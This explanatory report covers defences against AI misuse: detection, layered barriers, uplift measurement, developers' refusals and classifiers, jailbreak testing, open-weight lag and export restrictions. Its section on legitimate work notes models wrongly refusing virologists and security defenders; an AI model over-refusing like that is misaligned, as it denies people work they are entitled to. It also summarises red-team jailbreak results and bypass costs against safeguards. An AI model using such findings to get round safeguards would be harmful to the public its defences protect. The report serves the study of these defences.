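# Detection and barriers against AI-enabled misuse: how well they work and when they fail

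## What are detection and barriers, and how is their effect measured?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Scammers use chatbots to write to their victims, and propagandists fill fake accounts with generated text. Governments and AI developers also prepare for rarer, more serious cases, such as an untrained person building a biological weapon with a model's help. The two kinds of defence are detection and barriers. Detection means noticing a harmful attempt, product or actor so that someone can respond. Spam filters are a familiar example. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. A barrier is anything physical, legal or technical that makes a harmful act harder, costlier or riskier. Commercial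 drones, for instance, come with geofences, virtual boundaries at which the drone warns its operator and hovers in place. Many defences combine the two, as when a spam filter recognises spam and deletes it.

### Where defences act

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain. Someone first gains the capability to do harm, which usually requires other things besides an AI model. A person with a list of novel toxins, for example, must still obtain the ingredients and make one. The person then uses the capability, and harm follows. Defenders can step in at any of these points. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter account of the scheme, gives the example of pornographic deepfakes made without the subject's consent. A developer can block sexual images in its generator, a social media platform can detect the pictures and stop their spread, and a court can punish the maker.

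*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the later part of the chain more finely. It separates out measures that change which models exist and who can get them, and sorts the rest by what they try to prevent. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps a use that does occur from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. The paper's main example is spear phishing, a deceptive message tailored to one recipient. A company can avoid some of it by keeping staff contact details out of reach. It can defend itself with training, warnings about suspicious mail and a rule that a colleague must approve access to sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy beforehand by leaving false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen data.

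| Point in the chain | Kind of action | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains the AI capability | Restrict the model | Developers' safeguards, such as refusals and filters; managed access, meaning release only to checked users or only in part |
| Someone gathers what else the act needs, and decides to go ahead | Avoid | DNA-order screening, the need for laboratory skill, identity checks, the threat of punishment |
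| The act reaches its target | Defend | Recognition of AI-made media, payment controls, network defence |
| The damage spreads | Remedy | Compensation, spare systems, rapid repair |

Laboratory skill differs from the other entries because nobody created it as a barrier. It holds people back only because some practical knowledge is hard to convey in writing. Punishment comes last, but Bernardi and colleagues classify it as avoidance because it mainly affects people who have not yet acted.

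Defences near the start of the chain also tend to restrict more legitimate use. A developer that receives a question about breaking into a network often cannot tell whether it comes from a criminal or from a professional who protects that network, whereas a platform or a court can look at what the person did. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They still favour early restrictions where the possible harm is large and later measures are weak, though researchers disagree about how much to rely on restriction rather than on resilience elsewhere in society.

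### Denying, deterring and tracing

A defence can deny an attempt, deter it or make it traceable. Denial makes the attempt fail or withholds the means to carry it out, as when a supplier refuses an order. Deterrence discourages people from trying. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between people who may hold back because success looks too difficult and those who may do so because they expect a penalty afterwards. Tracing links an act or a file to its source so that somebody else can respond, but it prevents nothing by itself. For example, a developer might keep a database of its model's outputs and match it against text found online, although this would reduce privacy, require computing power and produce some false matches.

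An identity check on new accounts makes it harder for a banned user to sign up again, deters people who do not want their name attached to their requests, and gives the police a starting point for an investigation. These aims can conflict. Anderljung and Hazell point out that speed cameras lose much of their effect when drivers know where the cameras are. The same is true of many detectors, but people have to know that a camera or detector exists to be deterred by it.

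The effect of detection and barriers depends on the opponent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. A few weeks of extra work may make such a person give up, a ban may remove the best tool they can get, and they face a real risk of prison. A state can replace the tool, hire skilled people and protect its staff from prosecution. In a case described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. Status reports that the same user gave ChatGPT to edit suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. They also pointed to an effort with at least hundreds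 of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. The refusal did little to hinder that organisation, and people who work with the police have little reason to fear prosecution. Tracing did achieve something, because the user's descriptions led OpenAI's investigators to matching activity online.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Misuse is rare, so even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that a service has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and that its detector catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95 malicious users and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be correct. At ten minutes each, the 10,094 alerts would take one reviewer about 1,680 hours, most of a working year. If the service instead banned every flagged account automatically,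 it would shut out 9,999 harmless users.

A detector can score well in tests and still raise mostly false alerts if the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is low. Published tests often leave this rate out. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined software meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. One detector had a respectable score of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless case. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the detector was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary to 3.9% when all of them were easily mistaken for attacks.

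Detectors with the same overall score can have very different false-positive rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models detect insider threats in a simulated company, and two models scored 0.80 overall. One had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on normal activity and escalated three people for review, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and escalated forty-one.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example of the million users, suppose that a second check has the same error rates, looks only at flagged accounts and errs independently of the first. About 190 alerts remain, and 90 of them are correct, but the service now misses ten malicious users instead of five. Anderljung and Hazell suggest a practical version of this for AI models, in which a user is judged by a series of outputs rather than a single one.

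### What layers add

Requiring every check in a chain to flag a case before anyone acts reduces false alarms. Defenders more often layer their measures so that an attacker has to get past every one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this layered defence to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection but which together substantially reduce the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much a layer is worth.

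If three layers each stop 80% of attempts and fail independently, 0.8% of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through all of them. If the layers share a weakness, attempts that pass the first may also pass the others, and up to 20% get through, as many as with a single layer. Most real arrangements probably fall between these two cases. For example, if the second and third layers each miss half of the attempts that reach them, 5% get through.

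Independence is hard to achieve, even for people who try. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. A later study by Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern among twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Combining five versions by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Both results concern software faults, not misuse, but the same reasoning applies to misuse filters. If a developer builds a filter from the same model that it guards, the two may well miss the same requests.

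The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests show which safeguard is weak. Only a joint test can show how often the safeguards fail together, so multiplying the individual results cannot replace it.

Layers can also help by slowing attackers down until defenders discover them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes a blockade, in which at least one layer must hold, from a delay strategy, in which every layer may fall as long as defenders discover the intruder first. If defenders discover intruders at a constant rate λ and each of n layers delays the intruder by a time τ, the chance of getting through undiscovered is e^(−λτn), or about 0.7% with five layers and λτ = 1. Both calculations describe a single attempt, and attackers who can try repeatedly have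 better odds.

### Uplift

A safeguard on an AI model can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. Researchers call this addition uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring uplift in trials with three conditions. In the first, participants use ordinary tools such as web search. In the second, they use the AI. In the third, the AI attempts the task alone, which shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. Uplift is measured as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability.

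They also criticise a common substitute, red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Red-teaming reports rarely include a baseline without AI, so they can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not that those answers help anyone more than a search engine would. Proper trials are limited too, because researchers cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon. They use safer stand-in tasks instead, and performance on these does not always predict performance on the real task.

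Clymer and colleagues express uplift as a difference in risk, and their method turns a test of safeguards into an estimate of harm. Experts first estimate how many attempts novices make each year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), how long people are willing to persist (a distribution f), and the chance of success after a given time (p). The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

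Testers next measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the model adds that time to the novice's schedule. If a task takes ten weeks with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add five more, the novice reaches the same chance of success only in week fifteen. Anyone who gives up between those weeks never reaches it. The uplift is the remaining risk minus the risk with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

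Suppose, for illustration, that five attempts at misuse a year would succeed with an unprotected model, two with a protected one and one with no model. The safeguards then prevent three successes a year. They could prevent at most four, however many requests they refuse, because one attempt would succeed without the model. A defence outside the model, such as DNA-order screening, might stop that one too. The size of the effect cannot be judged from the ratio alone, because a rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million is a fivefold increase, and so is a rise from one in ten to five in ten.

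AI can also increase harm without making any single attempt better. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the total number of attacks with and without AI, calculated as the number of attackers times the attacks each one launches. The total rose in most of its scenario models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because so many versions of it are in use and partly because the word presumes an improvement that trials do not always find.

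### Displacement, and why blocked attempts mislead

A defence that stops an attempt may only cause displacement, in which the blocked actor switches to another tool, supplier or method. AI developers see signs of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also confirmed it had earlier disrupted an actor that its competitor Anthropic had recently flagged. Each developer sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own product.

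Research on ordinary crime gives a reason not to assume that blocked misuse will simply shift elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that changed the setting of a crime to make it harder to commit. Crime shifted in 26% of 574 observations, and in 27% the benefit spread beyond the project's target. In 13 studies that allowed an overall assessment, the projects tended to prevent more crime than they displaced. AI misuse may well shift more easily, since a scammer who changes chatbots needs only another account, while a burglar who changes district has to learn new streets. No comparable body of evaluations yet settles whether it does.

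The number of blocked attempts is easy for companies to collect but is a poor measure of harm prevented, partly because of displacement. The refusal in the Japanese case would count as a blocked attempt, although the campaign apparently went ahead. One user who rewords a request fifty times can add fifty to the total, as can fifty harmless users whom a filter misjudges. The count omits people whom the defence deterred and attempts that it missed. It can rise because the detector improved, became stricter or faced more attackers. To estimate harm prevented, an evaluator has to compare outcomes with and without the defence and check whether the same actors are active elsewhere.

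### Weak from the start, or weakened

A poor result today does not show that AI progress has eroded a defence, because the defence may never have worked well. Anderljung and Hazell report that a classifier OpenAI had recently released to recognise AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If one text in ten were AI-written, only about a quarter of the classifier's alerts would be right. It performed poorly from the start. Clumsy English, by contrast, used to give many readers a rough but useful warning of a scam. That warning has become less reliable, as OpenAI's 2026 report describes scammers using ChatGPT to make their messages less obviously non-native.

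To tell the two apart, researchers need at least two measurements of the same defence, each taken against the attempts being made at the time. These measurements can also show improvement. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) plot developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. The attack's success rate fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high, so the defence was weak and improving. For most safeguards, Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence of how well they work across the many real uses of AI, so there is no firm baseline for measuring a decline.

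## How much misuse do AI developers' own safeguards stop?

The safeguards on the best-defended AI models block most attempts to get dangerous help, and a skilled tester may need hours to get past them. But government testers found a way past every system they examined, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Nobody knows how much real misuse such safeguards prevent, because developers can count only the cases they notice.

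### From the training data to the police

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review by Isabella Duan and colleagues that the research organisation GovAI published in August 2026, describes five practices of leading AI developers. Developers filter the training data, train the model afterwards to behave well, monitor its use, control who has access, and test it before release. The test results influence both the terms of release and the design of the other safeguards. The review covers the use of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by people not acting for a state. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, outlines a similar sequence of training, software that blocks requests, and monitoring after release.

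AI developers can remove dangerous material, such as texts about making dangerous viruses, from a model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum groups this filtering with targeted unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this is in practice. Dangerous and ordinary biology overlap, so a crude filter also removes material that medical students need. Researchers have had better results from filtering single tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, than from removing whole documents. Filtering also doesn't keep a model from using facts it can look up later.

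A model that knows the answer to a harmful request may still decline to give it. After initial training, developers show the model many requests with the responses they want, and reward it for refusing the harmful ones. In OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, the model also learns the text of the company's safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. Instead of refusing outright, a model can give a partial answer, such as explaining how a disease spreads but not how to grow the virus. But refusal is a learned tendency, and it is least reliable for requests unlike those in the training examples. The institute also found that some systems refused certain malicious requests but directly answered others in the same category of misuse, even though the testers had made no attempt at evasion.

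Several developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that score the user's message, the model's answer or both, and block the exchange if the score is too high. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Checking every conversation this way takes a lot of computing power. Newer designs first run a lighter check on the model's internal activity and run a larger classifier only when something looks suspicious, which has reduced both computation and errors. A classifier may cover only one subject, such as biological weapons, and leave the model itself to refuse other harmful requests.

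SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why developers want both. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, a weakness SecureBio had not seen in earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. The versions with all the safeguards on always refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and before the public release OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. Testing only the finished product, with all its safeguards on, would have missed the fault. The case also shows that a safeguard can unintentionally get worse from one model to the next.

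The remaining steps apply to the user's account. A service can record flagged exchanges, and software or staff can review accounts that have several of them. These reviews matter because a user can spread a harmful aim over many requests that each look harmless, so a classifier has no reason to block any one of them. Even the whole series may resemble a student's work. Reviewing longer histories reveals more, but it reduces privacy somewhat and causes some false alarms, since real researchers also ask long series of related questions.

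If reviewers conclude that a user means harm, the developer can close the account. It can also inform the police, for example when it believes someone is in danger. A ban does little to stop a person who can easily open another account. A referral can have consequences beyond the developer's product, but staff have to judge a stranger's intentions from text alone, and the police have to identify that person.

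Developers differ in how many of these steps they take. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared company policies and noted that Meta's framework listed examples of measures, such as misuse filters and staged release, but did not prescribe a fixed set. xAI named safety training and filters on inputs and outputs, but did not connect them to the risk threshold it had set. In 2025, three leading companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

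### How hard safeguards are to get past

Testers measure safeguards by attacking them. A successful evasion is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of malicious requests to the same model. The simplest method is to run a fixed set of known attacks against every new release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such tests separately from attacks that unfold over a conversation. Fixed tests make versions easy to compare, but the developer may have trained the model on very similar attacks. Experts who look for new weaknesses test safeguards harder, and they usually report how long they needed.

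The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. This is progress, but the result covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects.

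Safeguards have improved less in other subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put the effort needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Part of this gap comes from what developers have chosen to protect. The institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Davies also found that open-weight models, which people can run beyond the developer's control, were about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones.

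OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) presented that model's safeguards as the company's strongest. In a 2026 test of the safeguards against cyberattacks, the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reported in May 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks the model carried out in several steps as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for subjects outside biology, but the models and requests were different, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

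More capable models are not automatically harder to misuse. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. A more capable model can even be easier to misuse if it understands things that the weaker classifier guarding it does not.

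The cost of breaking safeguards also varies widely between developers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions, using requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For such cases, the accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a minimum cost of finding one, if one exists.

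The paper warns that people whom one model turns away could look for another that helps them. If they do, a strong safeguard reduces their uplift only to what the most useful poorly defended model provides. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards would not have to wait for new research.

Another measure is the chance that a single attack succeeds. The table shows results for three models released in November 2026, taken from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, calculated from the company's biological figures as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. This calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently.

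| Model | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts | Biological, fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

Real attempts are not independent, since someone may learn from each failure or keep repeating an approach that never works on this model. The calculation still shows why developers monitor accounts as well as messages. A safeguard that fails on 3% of attempts offers little protection against a user who can try all day, but a good deal more if the developer bans accounts after a few flagged attempts.

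Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026 suggests that the skill needed to get past safeguards is unevenly spread. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Safeguards of this quality probably stop many people with little skill or patience, but a minority can get past them repeatedly.

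The hours that expert testers report needing to find a bypass can also overstate the protection, because only the first person to find it has to do that work. Others can copy the bypass if it becomes public, as happened with the system that was bypassed in ten minutes. How long a bypass keeps working may therefore matter as much as how long it took to find. Some developers pay outsiders to report weaknesses so that they can be fixed early.

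### What a bypass is worth to an attacker

A jailbreak shows that a model will answer, but not that the answer is correct or that the person asking could use it. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk. An evaluator needs an uplift model, such as the one Clymer and colleagues proposed, to convert hours of testing into an estimate of harm.

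When the institute used universal jailbreaks to get forbidden information, the answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The value of a bypass therefore depends mainly on what the model knows and what the user can do with that knowledge. By 2025, the best models exceeded the institute's baseline for biologists with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended questions.

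They also help people without that training. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts wrote plans for a virus experiment, some with leading AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 34% of the AI group would have. The study assessed written plans, and carrying one out requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats measures elsewhere in society as a complement to safeguards against biological misuse.

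Other kinds of misuse require less work after the model has answered. A scam message or forged document is nearly ready to use, so bypassing the safeguards accomplishes more of the whole task. Often the user doesn't need to bypass them, because the request looks legitimate. A propagandist's request for a persuasive news article looks the same as a journalist's, and a filter strict enough to stop the propagandist would make the product useless to the journalist.

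### What developers report from real use

Developers publish threat reports on misuse they find on their own services. In 2024, for example, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The operators had used its models to write articles and social media comments, but OpenAI found little sign that these reached a real audience.

Detection worked in these cases, but the bans only partly prevented misuse because the operators had already published their material. The bans took away a tool, and OpenAI's later reports show how limited that effect can be. The probable Russian operation came back, and the campaign against the Japanese prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The 2025 and 2026 reports do establish that monitoring can connect accounts to organised groups, which a filter on single messages could hardly do.

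More violent cases have also occurred. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites published accounts of lone attackers who used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Safeguards did not stop all of these people from using the models, but how much the models helped them is harder to determine.

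Readers also cannot tell from threat reports what share of misuse developers catch. For example, the same report of 40 banned networks in a year could come from a company that detected 80% of such networks and missed 10, or from one that detected 10% and missed 360.

The companies also report on themselves, choosing which cases to publish, and they have reasons to appear vigilant without making their products look dangerous. Outsiders can seldom inspect the conversations behind a case. Evidence from outside the company's service, such as matching posts on social media, can confirm that an operation existed, but not that the company found most such operations. Developers also vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so comparing two companies' ban counts would mean little.

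### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Stricter safeguards usually refuse more harmless requests as well. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests models on harmless requests too. Its index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same type of harm, then combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the refusals. It deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which makes the scoring less contentious but leaves out many requests that reasonable people would disagree about.

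In biology and computer security, people with legitimate reasons, such as vaccine researchers who need to know how viruses infect cells, can ask exactly the same questions as someone planning misuse. There is little public evidence on how often models wrongly refuse these professionals, and a low average error rate could hide a serious problem. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests, including 1,000 from virologists, and wrongly refuses 1,000 in total. Its error rate is only 0.1%, but if half of those refusals fall on the virologists, it refuses half of their requests.

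Refusing legitimate requests can also weaken security. A defender who cannot get help with a software flaw loses time, while an attacker may already be using a model with weaker safeguards. Some researchers will also switch to such models.

Developers reply that they can give wider access to users they have checked. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists trust-based access among the safeguards. Knowing who is asking helps when a question's wording reveals nothing about intent. But this kind of access helps a large pharmaceutical company more than a student or an independent security researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them. It also makes each check matter more, because an impostor who passes gets answers that the public version would have refused. The UK AI Security Institute notes that interfaces with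 fewer safeguards can introduce weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate.

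## How long does restricting access keep a capability from misusers?

In 2026, restriction kept the most advanced AI hacking capability out of general circulation for about five months. A rival company released a model with similar test scores after sixteen days, but that model had safeguards. In early December, the best model that anyone could download was 93 days behind the best commercial one in general ability. The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it, and researchers disagree about whether to put more effort into extending it or preparing for its end.

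### Forms of restriction

A developer can keep a model to itself, or it can choose managed access and offer the model, or a less guarded version of it, only to users it has checked. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish limits on use, such as a filter that blocks certain requests from everyone, from limits on users, such as a check of new customers against a government list of barred organisations. Both kinds usually require the developer to run the model on its own computers, because people who have the model's files can often remove the limits.

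Governments can add export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it supplies something to foreigners. The United States introduced wide-ranging controls on AI chips bound for China in October 2022 and applied the same kind of law to two AI models in June 2026. A hosted model reaches its users over the internet rather than through a physical shipment, so the 2026 rule had to define foreign users by nationality, and it covered foreign citizens living in the United States.

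Restrictions can also apply to what a developer needs to build a model. Cloud companies can check who rents large amounts of computing power, and researchers can leave a dangerous finding unpublished. Anderljung and Hazell consider limits on publishing technical insights blunt but sometimes justified.

### How a capability spreads anyway

A restriction on one company's model does not stop other companies from developing the same capability. The main techniques for building AI systems are widely known, and several developers have enough money and computing power to use them. A rival may then sell access to its own model with weaker safeguards, or publish that model's files.

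Publishing a model's weights makes it open-weight, which is irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A developer that hosts its model can monitor it, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer loses these options, and users can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

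Even then, the model does not reach everyone at once. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and is far too large to run on a home computer. People can rent such models from hosting companies or wait for smaller ones. In its list *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

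Theft could end a restriction without warning. A model is a set of files, and someone who copies them gets the model without the developer's monitoring or filters. A state that stole a model might keep it secret, so theft would not necessarily make the capability widely available. But it would give the capability to an opponent that refusals and account bans already do little to stop.

The remaining way to get a restricted capability is to reconstruct it. A developer can train its own model partly on another model's answers, a method called distillation, or rebuild a specialised tool from its published description. Withholding a model altogether prevents distillation because outsiders can't collect its answers, but managed access only makes distillation harder.

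### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the latest measurement of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. It scores old and new models on a common scale, then finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

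The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its files on 4 November. Other major releases were between 71 and 175 days behind at launch. A defender who plans around the average lag may therefore have much less time than expected.

Epoch AI calculated such an average in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so its figures do not show open-weight models steadily catching up. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software,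 estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Such figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 tests, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, which an index of public models cannot include.

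A general index is also a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. AISI measured hacking ability separately, with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and about seven months earlier on the networks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap widened after July.

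| Measurement | Period | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average; 6 by a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

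Kimi K3 illustrates the difference between general and specific ability. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at launch. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well it could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The most serious result lets an attacker run any program on the target. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 achieved this in none of 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

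### The restricted preview and the export directive

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan a general release and instead offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). AISI's tests supported Anthropic's description. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

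OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. The news site Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4% success rate on AISI's hardest set of tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. These differences are too small to show which model was better. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model therefore gave defenders only about two weeks before the public could use a comparable one. GPT-5.5 had safeguards that AISI's testers needed six hours to get past, so people without that skill had to wait longer for the full capability.

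In June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner, in any country, use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were American, so it switched both of them off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries were suddenly unable to use them, and some had presumably been relying on them for defence.

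Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a jailbreak that had uncovered software flaws. The company argued that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If it was right, the suspension denied attackers very little. Riegler and colleagues note that there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could already do. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak scores 0 when a public tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time.

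The government lifted the directive on 30 June, about three weeks after the models went offline. CAISI had tested the models' safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". In return, Anthropic had to meet conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting a model is necessary but not sufficient, because what an attacker can do also depends on the software built around the model.

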